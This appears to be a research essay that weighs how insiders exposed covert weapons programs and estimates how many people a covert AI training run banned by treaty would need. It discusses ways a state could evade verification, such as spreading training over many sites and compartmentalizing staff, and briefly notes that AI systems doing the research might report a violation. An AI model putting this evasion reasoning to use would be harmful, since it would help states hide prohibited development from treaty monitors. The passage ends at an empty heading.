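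By 1974 American agencies believed that Israel had "produced and stockpiled a small number of fission weapons", according to the National Security Archive. Jewish Virtual Library's *Special National Intelligence Estimate Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1974) includes the agencies' caveat that they could not prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that Israel had such weapons. The CIA released part of the assessment by mistake, and the *New York Times* put it on its front page in January 1978. In a poll from about 1976, cited in MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986), 62 percent of Israelis were convinced that their country had the bomb.

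Vanunu added detail and evidence that others could check. Wisconsin Project's *Israel's Nuclear Weapon Capability* calls his the first detailed account of the program's progress. He described the production of tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of a bomb, and physicists could cross-examine him, which they could not do with an anonymous official. But the United States had credible evidence of Dimona's purpose 26 years before the *Sunday Times* published his photographs. His case is therefore weak support for the premise that each informed person adds some chance of exposure. It better illustrates how long a program can survive after other states have found it, if they choose not to stop it.

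### Chang Hsien-yi and Taiwan

Colonel Chang Hsien-yi had much more effect on his country's program. He was deputy director of Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which had more than 1,100 staff by 1985, according to FAS. The institute presented its work as civilian research while developing the ability to make nuclear weapons quickly if the government ordered them.

Chang described his work for the CIA to CNN reporter Eric Cheung in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. Taiwan started its nuclear weapons project in 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test, and Chang joined a year later. The government sent him to train at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. He said the students it sent to the United States all understood they were there to learn skills for weapons development, though this was never put in writing. A civilian cover story can therefore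 deceive foreigners even when the staff know the real purpose.

The CIA needed more than a decade to recruit Chang. In 1969 or 1970 a man claiming to work for a nuclear power company telephoned him at Oak Ridge and offered him lunch. Chang declined and learned only years later that the caller was from the CIA. When CIA officers approached him again in 1980, during another trip he made to the United States, he agreed to talk and took a lie-detector test. He became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer in safe houses around Taipei, answered questions and supplied photographs of sensitive documents.

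Chang says he acted because he feared a war. China had warned that it would use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, and he believed the warning. The Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986 strengthened his conviction. In January 1988 the CIA moved him and his family to the United States. The United States then pressed Taiwan to close the program and sent specialists to help dismantle it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* recounts that Taiwan filled its secret reprocessing plant with concrete, using 50 trucks and most of the island's concrete output for the day.

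Washington had suspected Taiwan for years before Chang agreed to help. The CIA judged in 1974 that Taiwan was running its nuclear program "with a weapon option clearly in mind". In 1976 American officials sought a promise from Taiwan not to build weapons, and the next year scientists from Los Alamos scanned every fuel element in its research reactor, according to NTI. Taiwan still kept Washington uncertain about its nuclear program, according to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007). The Institute for Science and International Security concludes that Chang was not a spy in the 1970s, so the United States probably had at least one other source, whose name remains secret.

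Chang provided evidence that Taiwan could not explain away. David Albright, who wrote the institute's study, told Cheung that Chang was the most important informant in the case for shutting the program down. Chang may also have revealed the secret reprocessing plant. In March 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) relayed a report that Washington had learned of the plant from him. International inspectors had meanwhile found that fuel rods were missing from a Taiwanese nuclear site, so his information was not the only sign of trouble.

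### Iraq after the 1991 war

An Iraqi engineer revealed a large uranium enrichment effort that outsiders had largely missed. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations (UN) Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons work. Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons program. Then the engineer, whose name American officials withheld, reached American forces and told them Iraq was using electromagnets to enrich uranium.

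Electromagnetic separation sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve than the uranium-238, so it lands in a different collector. The Manhattan Project had used this method at Oak Ridge, but Western analysts considered it obsolete and were looking mainly for signs of gas centrifuges. American aircraft had bombed Iraq's main electromagnetic plant, at Tarmiya, though their planners apparently did not know what it was for.

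Inspectors knew what to look for from the engineer's account. In late June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying large magnet parts away from a military site near Fallujah, while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. In early July Iraq admitted to the electromagnetic program, which had run for roughly nine years and employed several thousand people. An earlier source might have exposed the program sooner, but before the war inspectors had no right to visit undeclared sites based on a tip.

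Four years later, on August 8, 1995, a much more senior insider fled to Jordan after a feud within the ruling family. Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the organization that developed Iraq's banned weapons. On August 22 he met the chief UN inspector, Rolf Ekeus, and colleagues in Amman for about three hours, according to *Note for the File*, a record by UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission.

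Much of the new information came from the Iraqi government, which released it after Kamel left because it did not know how much he would tell. Iraqi officials invited Ekeus to Baghdad before he had questioned Kamel. They insisted that Kamel had been hiding things from them and handed over crates of documents that they said they had found on his chicken farm. Ekeus told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that he did not believe the story and thought they were trying to make Kamel less useful to the inspectors.

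The documents ran to about a million pages. According to PBS, inspectors realized they had missed far more than they had suspected. The United Nations (1995) acknowledged that much of the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations and that inspectors had to revise some of their own assessments. Iraq had already admitted on July 1, before Kamel fled, that it had made biological agents for military purposes, but it had continued to deny putting them into weapons.

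Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after the regime promised to pardon him, and gunmen killed him within days. His death, like Vanunu's imprisonment, showed other insiders how severely they could be punished for disclosing secrets.

### Natanz and its disputed source

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. IAEA inspectors visited Natanz the following February and found a plant designed to hold tens of thousands of centrifuges. Iran had begun its centrifuge work in about 1985, some 17 years before the public learned of the site.

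The group says the information came from its own network inside Iran. Several journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence obtained it and used the group to make it public, which would have hidden the real source. American officials later said they had already known about Natanz. The group's announcement wrongly described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel. Independent analysts publicly identified it as an enrichment plant in December, after studying commercial satellite images.

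No staff member has ever been named as the source of the Natanz disclosure. The information could equally have come from a supplier, an intercepted message or a satellite photograph. Natanz is therefore not a clear case of exposure by an insider, although popular accounts often present it as one.

### A reactor found without a defector, and a huge program that stayed hidden

Syria began building a reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates, in about 2001, with North Korean help. It hid the reactor behind an ordinary-looking roof and walls and avoided the fences and air defenses that would have drawn attention. American analysts noticed the building on satellite images but could not tell what was inside.

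The decisive evidence reportedly came from computer files belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. According to several journalists' accounts, Mossad officers copied the files while he was visiting Europe and found photographs of the reactor taken inside the building. Israel bombed the site on September 6, 2007, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor.

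If these accounts are accurate, an insider gave the secret away unintentionally, and his loyalty did not prevent it. Hans Rühle, a former German defense official, gave a different account, writing that an Iranian general who had defected alerted the United States to the project. Intelligence services also have good reason to credit a stolen computer when the real source is a person still at work. The case shows that a state can lose a secret without a known defector, but it does not prove that nobody talked.

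The Soviet Union kept a far larger program hidden for much longer. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that developed biological weapons under cover of civilian pharmaceutical research. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed, banned such work. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, put its workforce at more than 30,000. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax leak killed at least 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

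The first insider to give the West a detailed account of the Soviet biological weapons program was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected in October 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat was founded, by contacting the British embassy in Paris while on a business trip. Pasechnik said he could no longer accept the purpose of his work. Britain and the United States raised his account privately with Soviet leaders, who denied it, and Russia did not admit to the program until 1992.

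Biopreparat is the strongest evidence against the view that a large workforce cannot keep a secret. It had over ten times as many people as Dimona, and even if only a tenth of them understood its purpose, that was still some 3,000 people. But the Soviet Union made it unusually hard for them to talk. Few citizens could travel abroad, there was no free press to print the story, and the Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors a worker could report to. Pasechnik defected on what was reportedly his first trip to the West. The secret may have lasted because the workers were loyal, or because hardly any of them ever had the chance to talk.

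### Insiders who invented their evidence

In 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, arrived in Germany and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence officers that he had helped build truck-mounted laboratories where Iraq made biological weapons. The officers gave him the code name "Curveball" and sent American intelligence about a hundred reports on his claims, but they did not let the Americans question him freely. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council as part of the case for war.

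No such laboratories existed. There had been warnings, including satellite images of a wall across the route Janabi said the trucks used. Some analysts attributed the wall to Iraqi deception. In 2011 Janabi admitted inventing the story and said he had wanted to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein, introduced journalists and American officials to defectors who gave dramatic accounts of hidden weapons. One of them, Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, claimed to have worked on secret storage sites across Iraq. A US Senate committee later found that the group had tried to influence American policy with false information from defectors.

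But Kamel, the minister who had run the programs, had told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its biological, chemical, missile and nuclear weapons. FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* points out that Powell cited Kamel's information about Iraq's past weapons without mentioning this statement. American investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. Officials had trusted a chemical engineer who was lying and disregarded Kamel's accurate statement.

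Janabi's case differed from Vanunu's mostly in how well his claims could be checked. Vanunu brought photographs, and independent physicists could question him about them. Janabi brought no physical evidence, the analysts who relied on him had hardly any access to him, and their governments already expected to find weapons. He was also seeking asylum, which gave him a reason to please his listeners.

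False witnesses make it harder for honest ones to expose a program. An intelligence service that has been fooled once may demand documents or photographs, which are dangerous to collect. A state hiding a program can exploit this by sending out false defectors or by discrediting a real one, as Iraq tried to do with Kamel.

### Patterns in the known cases

The table shows the number of years from the start of each program to the disclosure described above. In several cases, other governments had become suspicious long before that disclosure. The headcounts are rough and do not all measure the same thing.

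| Program | Headcount | Insider and apparent motive | Contact with foreigners | Years to disclosure | What outsiders already knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Dimona | About 2,700, with 150 in Machon 2 | Vanunu, technician: opposition to nuclear weapons, resentment, money | Moved to Australia after leaving his job | About 31 (1955–1986) | The United States suspected weapons work from 1960 and believed in an arsenal by 1974 |
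| Taiwan | Over 1,100 at Chang's institute | Chang, deputy director: fear of war with China | Trained in the United States, where the CIA approached him | 18 until he became a regular informant (1966–1984) | Strong suspicion by 1974 |
| Iraq, electromagnetic enrichment | Several thousand | Unnamed engineer: motive not public | Reached American forces after the war | About 9 (1982–1991) | Very little about this method |
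| Iraq, weapons work hidden from inspectors | Unknown | Kamel, head of the programs: family feud | Fled to Jordan | 4 after the order to disclose (1991–1995) | Inspectors had uncovered part of the biological program |
| Iran, Natanz | Unknown | None confirmed | Exile group published the information | About 17 (1985–2002) | American officials say they knew of the site |
| Syria, al-Kibar | Unknown | None confirmed | Official reportedly carried files to Europe | About 6 (2001–2007) | The building was visible, its purpose unclear |
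| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | Over 30,000 (Alibek's figure) | Pasechnik, institute director: conscience | Business trip to France | About 15 (1974–1989) | Suspicion, especially after 1979 |

All five confirmed insiders had contact with foreigners before or when they disclosed what they knew. Vanunu talked in Australia and London, the CIA recruited Chang in the United States, and Pasechnik waited for a trip to Paris. Kamel and the Iraqi engineer needed a border or a foreign army nearby. This pattern is partly true by definition, since a secret has to reach an outsider to come out. But it suggests that a state could reduce its risk considerably by keeping staff who know the secret inside the country, however many there are.

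Rank also affects the risk of exposure. Chang, Pasechnik and Kamel were all senior managers, although managers are a small minority of any workforce. They knew more than most workers, traveled more and were easier to believe. A state can reduce its headcount by cutting construction workers and guards, but it still needs the people in charge, so the chance of exposure would fall by less than the headcount.

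Workforce size by itself explains little in these cases. Biopreparat had the largest workforce and kept its secret longer than Syria's project, which was probably much smaller. The seven cases are too few, and countries such as Israel and the Soviet Union too different, to separate the effect of headcount from the effects of travel rules, cover stories and foreign interest. The table doesn't show that headcount is irrelevant either.

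A more serious problem is that the table omits programs nobody has exposed, so it cannot show what share of covert programs insiders give away. The same seven rows would appear whether there had been ten such programs or thirty. A nuclear arsenal deters other countries only if they know about it, which limits how many finished arsenals could be missing from the table. That limit does not apply to biological programs or abandoned nuclear projects.

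The absence of programs that stayed secret could also hide an effect of workforce size. Suppose insiders expose most large programs but only one small program in ten. A list of exposed programs would include that one and omit the other nine, so small programs could seem no better at keeping secrets than large ones. If small workforces do protect secrets, most of the evidence would be in programs the public has never heard of.

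Some recruited sources are probably missing from the table too. Chang's name became public because he disappeared from Taiwan and its authorities issued a warrant for his arrest. But whoever informed the United States about Taiwan's program in the 1970s has never appeared on a list like this one.

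## How many people a frontier training run needs

No state is publicly known to have run a covert AI program of the kind a treaty would ban, so there are no known cases with staff to count. The evidence for premise 3, that a prohibited training run needs a few hundred people, comes from companies that publish the names of the people who worked on their models. These companies had no reason to keep their teams small.

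Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed for three well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 people for GPT-4, 85 of them as core contributors. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, including 222 core contributors, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, including 712. "A few hundred" fairly describes GPT-4's team and perhaps Llama 3's, but Gemini's was several times larger.

### What contributor lists include and leave out

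Companies define "contributor" differently. Their lists omit data center workers and suppliers and, as Baker and colleagues note, probably some of the developers' own product staff. OpenAI's count of 287 also excludes Microsoft staff, although OpenAI thanks Microsoft's cloud division in its report for designing and managing the infrastructure. The count therefore covers the people who designed, trained and tested GPT-4, but few of those who kept its computers running.

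The lists also include people a covert program could do without. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, names 270 people in research and engineering and another 48 in business and compliance. Some of the technical work was for a commercial product, and a state that wants a model for cyber operations could skip it. For example, DeepSeek compared the model with one of Google's on 2,837 creative-writing tasks.

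Part-time work also inflates the lists, since an engineer who spent two weeks fixing one problem may appear beside someone who spent two years on the model. When assessing secrecy, though, it may be right to count that engineer, who could have learned what the model was for in the first week. It may also be right to count people who have left, since they presumably remember what they worked on. DeepSeek marked ten of its 270 researchers and engineers as having left the team.

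### Large and small teams since 2025

The largest developers' teams have grown. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) credits more than 3,000 people across Google, including operations staff, up from 1,254, though some of the increase may come from a broader definition of who counts as a contributor. DeepSeek's team also seems to be growing quickly. The number of its researchers and engineers whose first names begin with A to H rose from 50 in its V4 report to 83 in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). If the rest of the alphabet grew at the same rate, the full technical team would now be about 450. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, credits well over 100 people for its Kimi K2.5 model, according to the bibliography of *PACE* (2026).

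Smaller developers use far fewer people. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 52 contributors to a model from the South Korean company Upstage. Twelve of them worked at universities, including three in the United States, and a covert program would have to replace such people or do without them. The closest example of a state project is South Korea's A.X K2, which received government support under a program to build national AI models. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names 43 people: 18 in model engineering, 20 in data engineering, two in computing infrastructure and three in business and compliance.

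| Model | Core contributors | Everyone listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287, excluding Microsoft |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Not stated | Over 3,000, including operations staff |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Not stated | 318, including 48 in business and compliance |
| A.X K1 | 25 | 60 |
| Solar Open 2 | 39 | 52 |
| A.X K2 | Not stated | 43 |
| K2-V2 | 23 | 38 |

None of the models with fewer than 100 contributors is among the most capable, but training a less capable model can still break a treaty. K2-V2, an openly published model, has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The operations in a training run are commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. By that estimate, training a model of this size passes 10^24 operations after about 2.4 trillion tokens,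 and developers of similar models have typically used several times as many tokens. A team of 38 could therefore break the strictest proposed limit.

Small teams are hard to compartmentalize. *K2-V2* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) lists its 23 core contributors by task, and 17 of them appear under more than one. Linghao Jin, for instance, worked on two stages of data preparation, on training and infrastructure, and on evaluation. Someone who does all that knows how large the model is. A state could divide the work more strictly, but would then need more people or time.

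Turnover also raises the number of people who know about a program. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists 60 contributors to A.X K1, the predecessor of A.X K2. Only 35 of them are also on the K2 list, published seven months later, and the two models together involved 68 people. A covert program that trained a series of models would accumulate former staff in the same way, unless it stopped people from leaving.

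### Copying, improving and running a model

The size of the research team depends on whether a state wants to repeat a known method, improve on it, or only run a finished model.

Repeating a known method takes the fewest researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked on a company podcast in April 2025 how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, one of the researchers behind GPT-4.5, guessed five to ten people. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to break two of the four limits in the treaty proposals. If Paino was right, a serious violation could require only five to ten researchers.

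But his guess was about OpenAI's own staff, who had already built GPT-4 and a more advanced successor. They also had working software, prepared data and a data center that other people ran. A state without such experience would have to start with more people. It might recruit them from a company that had done the work before. That would make the estimate more realistic, but the recruits' former colleagues might wonder where they had gone.

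Advancing the frontier takes more people because most of the work comes before the final run. Researchers have to think of improvements, test them and discard those that fail. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, so promising ideas need larger tests. People have to write the code for each test, run it and interpret the results. Companies with hundreds of researchers are usually working on several improvements at once.

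A state can reduce this work by copying published research or stealing unpublished research. Under a general halt, though, there would be less new research to copy. To keep improving its models for years, a covert program would eventually need its own research staff.

Running a finished model takes fewer people than creating one, and only a few if the use is small in scale. But a state that trains a secret model presumably intends to use it. If military planners or intelligence analysts receive the model, they become additional insiders and may soon outnumber the researchers who created it. They might not know how the state trained it, but some would notice that it was better than any model the state had declared.

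### Builders, technicians and suppliers

The people who build and maintain data centers can outnumber the researchers. In December 2024 Meta and Louisiana officials announced a data center in Richland Parish, later named Hyperion. They expected about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent jobs. With fewer workers on site, secrecy would be easier to keep after construction than during it.

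Hyperion, with a planned capacity of more than two gigawatts, is much larger than most violations would require. But the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competent Chinese effort could hide 1.5 million H100s, which would draw about as much power, although newer chips would need less for the same amount of computation. A program of that size would need thousands of builders, even if they worked at different sites and in different years.

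A state could avoid much of the construction by using an existing building. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Electricians, pipefitters and network technicians still had to fit out the factory. A covert program might attract less attention by converting an ordinary government computing center, and it would need to hire fewer people because the center would already have staff.

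Some chips fail during a training run. Meta reported that one of its Llama 3 runs, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or almost eight a day. Most came from hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions without much human help, but someone eventually has to replace broken parts. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 1,000 chips would stop about once every two days, and a run on 100,000 chips would stop almost 50 times a day.

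Even a site with only a few thousand chips might need 20 people. Keeping one position filled day and night takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and each person works perhaps 35 of them after accounting for holidays and sick leave. Having two technicians and one guard on duty at all times therefore takes 15 people, and the rest are a manager and a few specialists. Staffing grows much more slowly than the number of chips, as Hyperion's 500 permanent jobs suggest.

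A covert program also has to obtain chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today, because such factories are too large and complex. The program therefore has to divert chips from existing manufacturers or buy them through smugglers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, has around 100,000 employees, but almost none of them would know where a particular chip went. The traders, shippers and customs officials who handled a diverted consignment would be fewer but more dangerous to the program, because they would know that the paperwork was false, although perhaps not what the chips were for.

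### Who would know that the run was prohibited

A prohibited training run is harder to recognize than a bomb component. An AI engineer may use the same chips, software and data in a legal run as in an illegal one. The difference could be the number of operations, a missing declaration or a test that nobody carried out.

Researchers who plan a training run know its size because they choose the number of parameters and tokens. Anyone with both figures can estimate the total number of operations within a minute. Someone who only filters web pages for the training data may see one part of the data and never learn the size of the model. A specialist who speeds up the code for one type of calculation could also work without knowing the total. If a run has several hundred staff, a state could probably keep some of them from learning its size by dividing the work this way.

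Technicians can count racks and see how much power the chips draw, but they may not know what program is running. AI chips are also used for scientific computing, so a manager could tell the technicians that theirs were modeling the weather. If the site trained AI openly, the manager could say that the run was below the limit or that the government had declared it. Most technicians would have no way to check what they were told.

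Baker and colleagues list the employees likely to have information about each type of violation. If a state falsely declares a training run, those who could notice include the researchers on the run, the officials who ordered the deception and any specialists who tampered with monitoring equipment. If the state secretly uses a known data center, the list also includes the staff who manage its computers. If the data center is hidden, the list grows to include builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers and the people who handled contracts and payments.

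Hiding a run inside a declared data center therefore requires fewer construction workers but may require experts in defeating inspection, who can be scarce. Baker and colleagues interviewed an academic who estimated that the United States had 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, including graduate students, and that only a handful of groups did very good work on attacking hardware. A state that needed such experts would have little choice about whom to recruit, as the Manhattan Project had little choice among physicists.

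People can have information about a violation without recognizing it. A builder who knows that a bunker has cooling for 20 megawatts might give an inspector a valuable lead without suspecting that the bunker broke a treaty. The staff who knew about the violation would mainly be researchers, senior site managers, some security and procurement officers, and officials.

Officials are easy to forget because contributor lists omit them. But a secret program needs them to authorize the work, find the money, obtain the electricity and tell the security services to leave the site alone. Baker and colleagues mention senior executives, advisory bodies and lower-level managers in both government and cooperating companies. These people would generally know that the work was prohibited, because they would have decided to hide it.

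### Spreading a run over many sites

Distributed training lets a state avoid building one conspicuous data center. In a common version, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites periodically share and combine their updates to the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. Scher and Thiergart expect violators to favor this method if an agreement bans large runs.

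A run on 100,000 chips would take 20 such sites. With 20 people at each, the program would have about 400 site staff, several times as many as one large site might need. It would also need 20 buildings, 20 power connections and more network engineers. Spreading the chips across sites increases the headcount even when the research team stays the same size.

But most of those extra people could know less. A site with 5,000 H100s, running alone, would pass 10^24 operations in about six days, so if that were the limit, a technician who understood the rules might well become suspicious. The same site would need almost 16 years to pass 10^27, the highest of the proposed limits. Under that limit, its staff could believe that they worked at an ordinary, legal data center while 19 others like it contributed to the same prohibited run. Perhaps only the site manager and a network engineer would have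 to know about the other sites.

Baker and colleagues expect that a training run spread across thousands of consumer devices would require many accomplices. Monitoring AI chips would not detect such a run, since the violator would not use any, but they think that checks on personnel could still work.

The device owners might not all be accomplices. A government could install the software on office computers under the pretext of a security update, and their users would notice little more than a noisy fan. The program would then need a few administrators rather than thousands of willing participants. However, a curious employee might find the software on any of those thousands of machines, and training over such slow connections might not work well enough to be worthwhile. Moderate distribution, over a few dozen sites that a state controls, looks more practical.

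### When AI systems do the research

Headcounts based on past models may soon be out of date, because AI systems are taking over parts of AI development. Scher wrote in June 2026 that leading companies were trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, but that people were still important. He expects AI systems to take on substantially more of the work within several years. He thinks they will probably do a large share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

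Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Two people had set up the agents, and a larger group read the agents' logs. In this experiment, automation replaced the people who would have written the code, but people still chose the questions and judged the results. Two papers are a small sample, and newer systems may do better.

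Scher argues that a covert project needs both human experts and chips until AI systems become capable enough at AI research. After that, "only compute is needed", apart from a copy of a sufficiently capable model. He doubts that company security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing one.

This argument applies to research, so it doesn't mean that a program could have no staff. Chips need a building, electricity and repairs. Baker and colleagues expect that people may remain as leaders, data center workers and overseers of the AI systems, even if AI could do all the engineering. The state would also have to trust those systems not to report the violation, which their developers might have trained them to do.

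Automation would mostly replace researchers, nearly all of whom know what they are working on. Technicians and builders, who often don't, would stay until robots could replace them. The number of staff who know what the project is for would therefore fall much faster than the total headcount.

### Low, middle and high estimates

These estimates combine documented team sizes with guesses about the rest of the workforce. All three assume that people still do most of the research.

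The low estimate is for a state that repeats a known method on 1,000 chips and exceeds a limit of 10^24 operations in about a month. It already has the chips and a suitable computing center, so it needs only a few contractors. Its research team of 25 is larger than Paino's five to ten but smaller than K2-V2's 38, and everyone on the team knows the project's purpose.

In the middle estimate, a state wants a model near the frontier and makes some improvements of its own. It trains the model with 10^26 operations, which takes 20,000 chips just under five months. The research team has 250 people, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V4's team. Of the 250, 50 do narrow tasks without learning the size of the run. The state converts an existing building.

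The high estimate is for a state that tries to advance the frontier with a training run of 10^27 operations, using 100,000 chips spread over 20 sites for more than nine months. Its research team has 1,000 people, a size between those of the Llama 3 and Gemini teams, and a fifth of them do not know the project's purpose. Each site has 20 permanent staff and needs 100 construction workers. Three of the staff and one construction manager at each site know what the site is for.

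| | Low: headcount (informed) | Middle: headcount (informed) | High: headcount (informed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 25 (25) | 250 (200) | 1,000 (800) |
| Site technicians, managers and guards | 15 (3) | 60 (10) | 400 (60) |
| Construction and fitting out | 10 (0) | 400 (5) | 2,000 (20) |
| Central security, procurement and supply | 15 (5) | 100 (25) | 400 (80) |
| Officials | 5 (5) | 30 (30) | 100 (100) |
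| **Total** | **70 (38)** | **840 (270)** | **3,900 (1,060)** |

The numbers for security, procurement and officials have the least evidence behind them, but changing them would affect the totals less than changing the size of the research team, which accounts for most of the informed staff in every column. Former employees would add to all three totals if the program lasted for years.

Premise 3's figure of "a few hundred" is roughly right for the middle case if it refers to informed staff, and too low if it refers to headcount. For a small violation, it is too high on either count. The 270 informed staff in the middle estimate fall within the 150 to 400 estimated for South Africa's bomb program in the late 1980s, so an AI program does not always have fewer people who could reveal it than a nuclear program does.

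Automation could reduce the number of informed staff more sharply than the total headcount. Suppose AI systems reduced the middle program's research team from 250 people to 20, all of them informed. The headcount would fall by only about a quarter, from 840 to 610, because the program would still have its builders and technicians. The number of informed staff would fall by two-thirds, from 270 to 90.

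## How headcount enters the probability of exposure

Cutting the informed staff of a covert AI program from 270 to 90 makes exposure less likely, but how much less depends on how likely each person is to reveal the secret. A program of either size will probably stay secret if hardly anyone ever talks, while 90 people are more than enough to expose it if many do. Premise 1 states only that each informed person adds some chance of exposure, not how large that chance is.

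### The formula

Let n be the number of informed staff and t the number of years the state must keep the secret. Let p be the defection rate, the probability that one informed person causes exposure in one year. Despite its name, this rate also covers whistleblowing, recruitment by a foreign service and careless talk. Assume for now that p is the same for everyone, stays constant over time and doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

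Each person has probability 1 − p of not exposing the program in a given year. Assuming independence across people and years, these probabilities multiply, so the probability that none of n people exposes the program is (1 − p)^n over one year and (1 − p)^(nt) over t years. For example, if p is 0.001, the chance that 100 people all keep the secret for a year is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent.

When p is small, 1 − p is almost equal to exp(−p), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance that everyone keeps the secret is then exp(−npt), which gives:

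Probability of at least one exposure = 1 − exp(−npt)

The product npt is the expected number of exposures. When npt is well below 1, the probability of exposure is roughly npt, so doubling the staff roughly doubles it. When npt is 1, the probability is 63 percent, and when npt is 3, it is 95 percent. Beyond that, extra staff add little to the probability because exposure is already almost certain.

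This formula depends on n and t only through their product, the number of person-years. A secret that 300 people keep for ten years is as likely to be exposed as one that 1,500 people keep for two, because both total 3,000 person-years. A state can therefore halve the exponent by halving its informed staff or by finishing in half the time. If the headcount changes from year to year, the number of person-years is the sum of the yearly headcounts.

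### 5,000 people for ten years, or 300 for two

Suppose a weapons program has 5,000 informed staff for ten years and an AI program has 300 for two years. The weapons program accumulates 50,000 person-years, about 83 times the AI program's 600, because it has about 17 times as many informed staff and runs five times as long.

| Defection rate per person per year | 5,000 people for 10 years | 300 people for 2 years |
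|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 (1 in 250,000) | 18% | 0.2% |
| 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 99% | 6% |
| 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | Nearly 100% | 45% |
| 0.01 (1 in 100) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Headcount matters most at intermediate defection rates. At 1 in 250,000, the weapons program would probably keep its secret too, so the AI program's small staff reduces a risk that was already modest. At 1 in 100, the small staff hardly helps. The gap between the two programs' probabilities of exposure is widest, at about 94 percentage points, when p is around 0.00009.

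An AI program would lose the whole advantage of its smaller workforce if each of its staff were 83 times as likely to cause exposure as each member of the weapons staff. A smaller difference would still matter. If p were 0.0001 for the weapons staff and ten times that for the AI staff, the AI program's chance of exposure would rise from 6 to 45 percent. The rates could well differ, since Scher and colleagues suggest that people working on a secret training run may fear what it could produce.

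The example's two-year period also favors the AI program. If the state used its model in secret for another eight years and the same 300 people still knew about it, the ratio would fall from 83 to 17. At a rate of 0.0001, the chance of exposure would be 26 percent instead of 6 percent.

### An attempt to measure the defection rate

The best-known estimate of p comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used nearly the same formula to calculate how long people could have hidden a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer. He estimated p from three American scandals that insiders had exposed.

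The first was PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance program that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, exposed it in 1972. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst made public in 1998.

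For each case, Grimes took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time the secret came out, and calculated the lowest p consistent with this. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, gave about 0.0000041. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people and 25 years, gave about 0.0000042. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gave 0.000245, about 60 times as high.

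Grimes used the lowest of these rates to favor the conspirators as much as possible. He calculated how many people could keep a secret with no more than a 5 percent chance of exposure. His answers range from 2,531 people for five years to 125 people for a century, and all come to roughly 12,500 person-years. A covert AI program with 600 person-years would be far below this limit. At the FBI rate, though, the limit would be only about 210 person-years, and the program's chance of exposure would be 14 percent.

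He also claims in his summary that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable". At his lowest rate, 1,000 people would have an even chance of keeping a secret for about 170 years. At the FBI rate, the figure is about three years, which makes the claim much more plausible.

### Errors in the formula

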